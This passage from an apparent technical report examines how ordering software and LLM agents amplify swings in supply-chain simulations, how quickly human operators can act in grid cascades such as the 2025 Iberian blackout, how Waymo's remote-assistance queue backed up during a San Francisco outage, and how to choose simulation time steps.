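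With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew over the weeks, because an unusual order in week 5, for example, changes the stock level in week 8, and the agent responds to that.

Part of the variation in a real chain comes from customers and part from the agents. For any position and week, the total variance splits exactly in two:

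Var(q) = Var(average order for a given demand) + average of Var(q for that demand).

Part of the variation in orders is the usual effect of changing demand. Another part arises even when demand is constant, and Long and colleagues call its growth up the supply chain the decision bullwhip. To isolate it, they held customer demand at 4 cases a week throughout the game, and orders still diverged from run to run, most of all upstream. Sharing sales data can't remove this variation, because it isn't caused by a problem with the demand data.

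Their theoretical model shows how small differences build up. Suppose every agent follows an order-up-to rule with exponential smoothing, but its target varies at random with a standard deviation σ. The variance between runs at position k is then at least

2σ² · (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹),

where Γ is the amplification at one stage. With the value of 3.4 from above and a σ of one case, the retailer's orders differ between runs by a standard deviation of at least 1.4 cases, and the factory's by at least 10.5. The factor 2 appears because ordering one case too many this week means ordering one too few next week. Much smoother forecasts, with Γ at 1.2, would still leave the factory at about 3.3 cases. Real language models need not follow this formula, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, and the model also allows negative orders.

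Long and colleagues tried to reduce the differences between runs by asking the model 10 or 100 times per decision and taking the most common answer, but the differences remained. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and repeat the same poor reasoning. Repeated poor reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since an agent that made the same mistake in every run would have high but consistent costs. Perhaps several orders are almost equally likely, so that even the most common of 100 answers can differ between runs, and the supply chain then magnifies the difference.

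Two other remedies worked. The table shows the results for Qwen-3 4B over 30 games of 25 weeks.

| Version | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with a budget limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Trained together on simulated games | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The budget limit caps an agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand. It mainly stops an agent that has run out of beer from placing an enormous order.

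The model was trained with reinforcement learning. It played groups of games, and the algorithm made decisions more likely if they led to lower costs than the group's average. Demand in the training games varied randomly around an average that stayed constant during each game, so the jump from 4 to 8 cases in the test was new to the model. This makes the result more convincing, although the test used only one demand pattern.

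When Long and colleagues trained four separate models, each on its own company's costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training. They take this as evidence that training needs system-wide costs. But their successful version also scored each decision by the costs of the agent that made it. It differed by using one shared model that learned from all four positions. Companies may therefore need to pool experience from every part of the chain, which competitors or even suppliers may be as reluctant to share as their accounts.

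### Are the students a fair comparison?

The student teams' costs averaged $3,207 but varied widely. The best team spent $695.50 and the median team $1,735, while four of the eleven teams spent more than $4,700. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, which spent $208,920, as an anomaly.

The best agents' saving is 80% against the average human team, 62% against the median team and 6% against the best team. GPT-5 mini without help cost 33% less than the human average, according to the paper, but more than seven of the eleven teams. The average is still relevant to a company that has to pay for its bad teams too. The 25-week game has only six usable teams, whose listed costs average about $6,239, not the $6,739 printed in the paper. The best of them cost $1,582.50, almost exactly the same as the untrained Qwen model. The trained model cost far less, at $952, which is the strongest evidence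 in the paper that such agents can order better than people.

Students are a reasonable stand-in for managers in this game, according to earlier studies that Long and colleagues cite. Comparing students with a language model is more awkward because the prompt names the Beer Distribution Game. The model was probably trained on some of the decades of published material about the game's demand pattern and the mistakes to avoid, whereas most students were presumably playing for the first time. Removing the name from the prompt would be an easy way to check whether this matters.

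The tables also include no results for a simple program such as an order-up-to rule. Such a rule costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same order for the same inputs, so a company choosing software needs to know whether a trained language model beats it.

The chain is simple, with one product, one supplier at each stage, and a fixed delivery time except when a supplier runs short. No company can switch suppliers, go bankrupt or lose customers for good. These simplifications make it possible to trace an unusual order up the chain, but they leave out most of what could limit the damage in practice, such as a salesperson phoning the customer to confirm an order for 400 cases.

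### Ordering software in a multi-sector model

In models that give each business a fixed recipe of inputs per unit of output, such as Dubaniowski and Heinimann's, businesses order in proportion to what they make, so the bullwhip ratio is always 1. To represent ordering software, a modeller has to add at least a forecast, a stock target, and a record of what is on order.

The difference is largest when another sector fails. Suppose a substation fire closes a warehouse for three days and its customers switch to a second warehouse, doubling demand there from 50 pallets a day to 100. The second warehouse uses the moving-average rule with L = 2 days and p = 4 days and holds no safety stock, so customers wait for any pallets that are out of stock. In the table, one pallet that arrives one day late counts as one late pallet-day.

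| What the second warehouse does | Orders on days 1 to 8 | Late pallet-days |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 125, 125, 125, 50, 25, 25, 25, 50 | 225 |
| Follows the rule with a cap of 110 pallets a day | 110, 110, 110, 95, 25, 25, 25, 50 | 270 |
| A planner holds the forecast at 50 from day 1 | 100, 100, 100, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 300 |
| A planner resets the forecast to 50 on day 2 | 125, 75, 100, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 275 |

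A supplier that applies the same rule to the warehouse's uncorrected orders would order 162.5 pallets a day from its own factory for three days, 50 on the fourth, and none for the next four days. The factory could therefore run out of work after the power is back, and a model that covers only the warehouse would not show this.

In supply chains, the steadiest orders commonly leave customers waiting longest. *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* (Chen and Samroengraja, 2004) compared two ordering policies for a chain with several retailers, and the one with much steadier orders often cost more. A simulation should therefore record shortages and costs as well as the size of the swings in orders.

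The modeller needs to know the forecast window p, or the smoothing weight, and what the program counts as demand. If the closed warehouse's program records days without power as days of zero demand, it will cut its target just before customers return. With the same settings, one such day leads to an order of zero, followed four days later by an order of 75 pallets, when the zero drops out of the average. Many companies exclude such days, but somebody has to mark them. Even when a learned policy is frozen, its forecast still changes, because recent sales are among its inputs.

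A road closure can cause a surge in orders without any change in demand. If the program's estimated delivery time increases from two days to four, its target rises from 100 pallets to 200, and it orders the extra 100 at once. If ten warehouses use the same software and traffic data, the supplier receives orders for 1,000 extra pallets on one day. The ratio for a single stage also doubles, from 2.5 to 5, while the longer delivery time lasts.

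**Order caps.** A cap on orders prevents panic buying in normal times but can cause a shortage in an emergency, so the modeller should find out which caps would still apply then. A cap can be set in the ordering software, a budget or the supplier's contract. For example, a cap of twice the expected customer demand in a 25-week Beer Game is 368 cases. If a rival's brewery burned down and demand rose to 20 cases a week instead of 8, customers would want 436 cases in total. An agent with the 368-case cap would reach it in week 22, even if it ordered no more than it sold.

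**Human overrides.** A simulated override needs a trigger, a delay and a chance of being wrong. In the example, the planner who resets the forecast on day 2 adds a swing in orders, because the software has already ordered for a higher target and the reset reverses that. If the closed warehouse never reopened, holding the forecast at 50 would leave customers 100 pallets behind every day, while the rule alone would have caught up by day 6. On day 1 the planner often can't know whether the warehouse will reopen. Some contracts also limit overrides. Lee and colleagues describe a typical one that lets a buyer change its first forecast by up to 30% and the next by up to 15%, after which the order is binding.

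**Language-model agents.** As with the battery agent, a modeller who runs the real model and prompt has to repeat the entire crisis many times. Repeating only the retailer's decisions would badly understate the risk, because those varied least between runs. Running the order-up-to rule through the same crisis is also useful, because any swing that appears with both the rule and the agent comes from delays in the chain, and changing the software would not remove it.

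## Automation faster than its human operators

The planner who overrode the warehouse's ordering program had a whole day before the next order went out. A grid operator may have only seconds before the next breaker opens. Whether a person can change the outcome depends on the time margin:

M = T − (t_notice + t_decide + t_coordinate + t_act)

T is the time from the start of a problem to the next automatic action. The terms in brackets are the times a person needs to notice the problem, decide what to do, agree on it with others and carry it out. If M is negative, the automatic action happens before the person can respond, however good their decision is.

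The times involved in running a grid range from milliseconds to tens of minutes.

| Action | Time | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| A relay disconnects a faulted line | Under 0.1 seconds | Device |
| A data centre leaves the grid at the third voltage dip, July 2024 | 16 seconds | Device |
| Two control rooms reach each other | 2 minutes (assumed) | People |
| Dispatch software sets new outputs for power stations | 5 minutes | Software |
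| Control-room software re-checks whether the grid is secure | 5 or 10 minutes | Software |
| An operator clears an overloaded line by changing generation | 15 minutes or more (assumed) | People |

The two assumed figures come from *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger, 2012). The interval between security checks is typical of control rooms, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry.

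For an overloaded power line, a modeller can calculate T. A line carrying too much current heats up, sags and eventually trips. Anghel, Werley and Motter, in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, derive the time this takes from the line's heat balance. If the line had been running steadily, their equations reduce to

T = τ · ln[(x² − x₀²)/(x² − 1)],

where x₀ is the old load as a fraction of the line's rating, x is the new load, and τ sets how quickly the line warms. (Their printed formula has the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, which would make every time negative.) Suppose τ is 15 minutes, the line was at 80% of its rating, and the operator needs 15 minutes.

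| New load | Time until the line trips | Time margin |
|---|---|---|
| 108% | 17.3 min | +2.3 min |
| 120% | 9.0 min | −6.0 min |
| 150% | 3.8 min | −11.2 min |

The margin usually shrinks as a cascade proceeds, because each lost line pushes its load onto the others. Anghel and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 nodes that lost four major lines at once, which overloaded four more by 8% to 20%. With no response, nothing else happened for 3.6 hours. Then two lines dropped out, the next followed 12 minutes later, another 24 minutes after that, and the last about two minutes later, which cut off 974 MW. An operator who acted at the start would have needed to disconnect only 73 MW of customers. The simulated lines heat up more slowly than most real ones, so the 3.6-hour wait is longer than is typical, but a long wait followed by a rapid collapse is realistic for overloads.

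### Four ways to model an operator

Cascade models represent the operator in roughly four ways. The table shows how much this choice affects the result for a line that will trip after 12, 16 or 20 minutes, given a hypothetical operator who takes 15 minutes on average to act.

| Operator model | Trips at 12 min | Trips at 16 min | Trips at 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal and instant | Saved | Saved | Saved |
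| Fixed delay of 15 min | Lost | Saved | Saved |
| Random delay, standard deviation 5 min | Saved 27% of the time | Saved 58% | Saved 84% |
| State machine: 2 min to contact a neighbour, then 15 min | Lost | Lost | Saved |

An operator who acts instantly is the simplest to program, but Schläpfer and colleagues criticise earlier cascade models for ignoring the time that corrective action takes. A fixed delay accounts for this time but makes the result all or nothing.

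*The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution Systems* (Bessani, Fanucchi and colleagues, 2016) draws each operator response time from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a fifth of its mean. Affected customers stay without power until the operator has decided how to reroute it. On a small test network, compared with an instant operator, a mean response time of 60 minutes raised the average customer's time without power by about 19%, from 0.95 to 1.14 hours a year. Failures of the communication network had a much larger effect, roughly doubling the figure from 0.46 to 0.95 hours.

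That result probably understates the importance of response time on a large grid. Failures in the test network were so rare that they hardly ever overlapped, and Bessani and colleagues point out that on a large system another failure may occur while the operator is still deciding. The simulated operators also always choose the best switching. Their response times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of 3, which practically rules out the 45 minutes a confused operator might take.

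A state machine lists the conditions an operator can be in and the rules for moving between them. In Schläpfer and colleagues' model, an operator is idle until a line reaches its rating and triggers an alarm. If the line connects two control areas, the two operators spend two minutes making contact. The responsible operator then spends the response time finding a solution, and an optimiser calculates the smallest change in generation that brings the line down to 80% of its rating, cutting off customers only as a last resort. Each line trips automatically if its flow reaches a random threshold between 100% and 140% of its rating.

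The simulation used a standard test grid with 120 lines and three control areas, loaded so heavily that any further increase would have overloaded lines even without a failure. When the operator's response time doubled from 15 to 30 minutes, the unserved energy caused by the grid splitting into separate parts rose by about 26%. An operator who took five hours still cut this unserved energy by about 30% compared with no operator.

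The five-hour result shows that the model omits line heating. A line at 120% of its rating with a threshold of 130% can stay connected indefinitely, so the operator only has to act before demand changes or new failures occur. In the earlier example, the same overload trips the line in nine minutes, so the model almost certainly makes slow operators look too useful. Including heating could raise or lower the 26%. If most overloaded lines tripped within ten minutes, the difference between responding in 15 and 30 minutes would nearly vanish, because both would usually be too late.

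The model also leaves out voltage, which limits its most reassuring result. On a model of the Swiss grid, an operator with a 15-minute response time prevented a large share of the blackouts above 200 MW but few of the small ones. Schläpfer and colleagues explain that a large blackout usually needs a long sequence of line failures, which gives the operator more chances to step in. This is reasonable for overloads, but the 2025 blackout in Spain, Europe's largest in two decades, came from rising voltage and took little more than a minute.

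Anghel and colleagues model operator mistakes as well as delay. When a line is overloaded, their operator may correct the problem, disconnect the line to protect it, or overlook the overload, each with its own probability. In their published comparison of strategies, however, the operator always makes the correction, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of mistakes.

The comparison shows that acting early to gain time can greatly increase unserved demand. Operators who kept every line below 90% of its rating left an average of 10.7 MW of demand unserved, compared with 0.35 MW for operators who stepped in at 100%. Their power cuts were only about a third more frequent, but the average cut left more than 20 times as much energy unserved. The failure rates were not based on real utility data, so the size of the gap can't be applied to real grids.

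### The Iberian blackout, step by step

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The timeline below combines ENTSO-E's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), with the longer account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

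| Time | Event | Time to next event | Could a person have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes | – | Yes, and operators did |
| 12:22 to 12:32 | The swings are over | 10 min | Yes, but with no obvious reason to |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points | 57 s | Only with an action prepared in advance |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, 355 MW lost | 19 s | No |
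| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz trip, 727 MW lost | 1 s | No |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several regions trip, 928 MW lost | 2 s | No |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | 2 s | No |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | 3 s | No |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | – | No |

Voltage on a high-voltage grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they produced less. When about 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced output after 12:32, they raised the voltage, and every plant that then tripped because of high voltage raised it further.

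Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because the swings had lowered the voltage. They had also damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which worked but raised the voltage. Each decision was reasonable at the time, but together they left the grid less able to handle a rise in voltage.

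An operator who needed 30 seconds to notice the rising voltage, 60 to decide, 30 to agree the switching with a colleague and 10 to carry it out would take 130 seconds, which is optimistic for an event nobody had seen before. In Spain, synchronism began to fail 79 seconds after the voltage started to rise, so the operator would have been 51 seconds too late. PJM's operators needed nine minutes to rebalance their grid after the Virginia disconnection of 22 July 2026 (a separate event from the one in July 2024). That was quick, but about seven times as long as the time available in Spain.

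An operator who started at 12:22 would have had nearly nine minutes to spare before the transformer tripped, but there was little to react to at that point. By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, and Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV in some conditions. Some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, so the grid could be within its limits and about to lose power stations. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a voltage of 435.4 kV when one substation tripped, although the trip may already have affected the reading.

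The official time thresholds were also too long for an event this fast. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN*, a post on a Spanish legal blog, reproduces a section of the panel's report according to which the voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of normal for 16 seconds. European rules for classifying incidents count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so under those rules Spain had no overvoltage violation before the blackout, although overvoltage caused it.

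EPRI argues that there were earlier warnings, including voltages that rose into the emergency range at several places that morning and large, rapid fluctuations that indicated poor voltage control. A power station had also dropped out the night before and was not replaced, which left the number of scheduled voltage-controlling units at its lowest in 2025. If EPRI is right, the best chance to intervene was the previous evening, more than 12 hours ahead. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review and have an interest in how much of the blame falls on the grid operator, but others can at least check the count of power stations.

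Operators also made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mainly of reactors and lines, by EPRI's count. If they took place over four hours, that is on average at least one every two and a half minutes, whereas the software that checks the effect of such changes typically runs every five or ten minutes. Operators could easily have switched something before seeing the effect of their previous action. EPRI notes that the public reports don't document which of these tools the Spanish control room had.

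Speed alone would not have prevented the collapse. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed in both countries but did not stop it. Load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of generation. It also leaves power lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations, as reported by Power Magazine, indicate that larger reserves of reactive power overall could have prevented the cascade. The magazine does not report a separate result for the idle reactors. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically.

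### Robotaxis that waited for people

During the San Francisco outage of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and waited for human help rather than acting before people could intervene, and there were too few people to help them. A car that is unsure how to proceed contacts a remote operations team, where a person suggests what to do but does not drive the car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars.

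Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars are supposed to treat such junctions as four-way stops, but some first requested confirmation from staff, under a precautionary rule the company had adopted early in its deployment. The rule had worked in smaller outages, but this time the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars stopped in junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that some blocked emergency vehicles and that he called Waymo's chief executive to get them off the road. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

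A simple model shows how quickly such a backlog builds up. Suppose staff can answer 30 requests a minute, for example 15 people who take 30 seconds each, and 60 arrive. With arrival rate λ and capacity μ, the number waiting after t minutes and the delay for a new request are

Q = (λ − μ)·t and W = Q/μ.

After 10 minutes of overload, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 10 minutes to reach a person. If arrivals then fall to 10 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 20 a minute and takes another 15 minutes to clear, so the 10 minutes of overload cause 25 minutes of delays.

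These rates are invented and probably higher than Waymo's. Even if all 7,000 crossings fell within eight hours, they would average only about 15 a minute, and not every crossing produced a request. But the delay depends only on the ratio of arrivals to capacity, so 6 requests a minute with a capacity of 3 would also produce a ten-minute wait after ten minutes.

The fleet's size limits the queue, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If 1,000 moving cars send 60 requests a minute, each car sends one about every 17 minutes. As cars stop, fewer requests arrive, and in this model the queue levels off at 500 cars, each waiting about 17 minutes. A simulation that checks only whether the queue stops growing would miss that half the fleet is standing in the road.

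The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If 10 of 300 waiting cars are blocking a fire engine's route and staff take the oldest requests first, those cars may wait ten minutes. If staff answer those 10 first, they all have an answer within 20 seconds. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says that he has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the automated driving industry, and that a bad one could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so some requests can't be resolved until others are.

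Several experts first told reporters that the outage had probably cut the mobile phone service connecting the cars to remote staff. Smith, who calls his explanations speculation, adds that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Three days after the outage, Waymo attributed the problem to the backlog. The cause matters in a simulation because doubling the staff would remove the queue in the example but would not help cars that had lost their connection.

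Waymo's main remedy is a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the model, this lowers λ, the rate of requests. Halving the requests removes the queue as well as doubling the staff does, and costs much less. But the update also transfers those decisions from people to the cars, so a modeller should ask what happens when the outage information is wrong.

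### Does a person with an override make automation safe?

Operators of fast automation often say it is safe because a person can override it. That argument depends on four premises:

1. The person notices the problem.
2. The person understands it.
3. The person has time to act before the next automatic action.
4. The person has the capacity to deal with it alongside everything else.

Operators can lack the information, understanding, time or capacity to intervene. Spanish operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. They also couldn't see most rooftop solar systems, some of which tripped as the voltage rose. They understood the power swings well enough to stop them, but didn't foresee what their remedy would lead to a few minutes later. In the last 79 seconds, they had no time to act.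 In Waymo's case, staff lacked capacity.

The argument also depends on the override working, a premise people rarely state. A Spanish operator who disconnected customers by hand at 12:33 would only have repeated what the automatic scheme was doing.

The premises tend to fail together. If each of the four holds 99% of the time on an ordinary day, independently of the others, the override works about 96% of the time. In a crisis, alarms multiply, the situation is unfamiliar and every margin shrinks. If each premise then holds only half the time, the override works once in 16 attempts. Most experience with overrides comes from ordinary days, so a modeller who estimates the success rate from past records will probably put it far too high for a crisis.

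Human operators are still useful when they have enough time to act, including the day before an event. They stopped the power swings in April 2025, and in Anghel and colleagues' example early action reduced the loss from 974 MW to 73 MW. Operators can also decide in advance what a device should do, for example by choosing the voltage at which reactors switch in automatically. They should stagger those settings, as Germany did for its solar inverters.

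Automation that waits for a person must be safe while it waits. Smith writes that a car arguably can't be classed as able to manage without a person ready to take over if it pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not. A simulation should therefore represent what the controller does while it waits, as well as how long the person takes to respond.

### Choosing the time step

A simulation with a five-minute step, the length RL2Grid uses, could have steps at 12:30 and 12:35 on the day of the Iberian blackout. It would show a working grid and then a blacked-out one or, if its rules ignored fast events, a working grid both times. If the steps were timed at random, there would be a 26% chance that one landed within the 79 seconds of rising voltage, and it would capture only a single moment of the cascade.

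A long time step can also give the operator time that a real operator would not have. Suppose a fault pushes line A from 80% of its rating to 120%, and line B from 80% to 108%, with the same τ as before. An operator starts working on both and will finish after 15 minutes. A trips after 9.0 minutes, and its load moves to B, which rises to 150%. B is already warm, so it trips at 10.4 minutes, before the operator finishes. If B had stayed at 108%, it would have lasted 17.3 minutes, and the operator would have saved it.

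With a five-minute step, the simulation registers A's failure at minute 10 and would register B's at minute 15, the same step in which the operator finishes. B survives if the program applies the operator's correction before it updates the line temperatures, and trips otherwise. The result therefore depends on the order of these updates in the code, which nobody chose with the operator in mind.

An event-driven simulation avoids this by moving from one event to the next instead of advancing in equal steps. Anghel and colleagues keep a list of future events in order of time. Applied to the two lines, the method works like this:

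1. The list holds "A trips at 9.0", "operator finishes at 15" and "B trips at 17.3".
2. The program jumps to 9.0, disconnects A and recalculates the flows.
3. It calculates B's temperature at that moment and its new time to trip.
4. It deletes "B trips at 17.3" and inserts "B trips at 10.4", which is now the earliest event.

The program computes nothing between events, so it can simulate long periods. Schläpfer and colleagues, who also model outages and operator actions as events in time, needed about 50 hours on an ordinary desktop computer to simulate roughly 1,000 years of their test grid.

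Discrete events poorly describe a voltage that rises continuously, because the rise determines when the next device trips. A modeller can instead use a multi-rate simulation, which takes short steps only around fast events such as the Virginia voltage dips. Simulating a whole day in 10-millisecond steps takes 8.64 million steps. Using five-minute steps for the day, plus 10-millisecond steps for the two minutes around a cascade, takes about 12,300.

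The saving depends on knowing when to switch to short steps. A simulation that waited for the first large power station to trip would switch 57 seconds too late for the Iberian blackout and miss the solar and wind plants that had already reduced their output. A better trigger would be how fast voltage is rising. Enlit World reports that the panel wants grid operators to plan for rapid voltage rises and set their alarms accordingly, and a simulation could use the same alarm to shorten its steps. The slow part of the model would then have to calculate voltage. Schläpfer and colleagues and Anghel and colleagues both use a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves voltage out, so neither model could reproduce the Iberian cascade at any time step.
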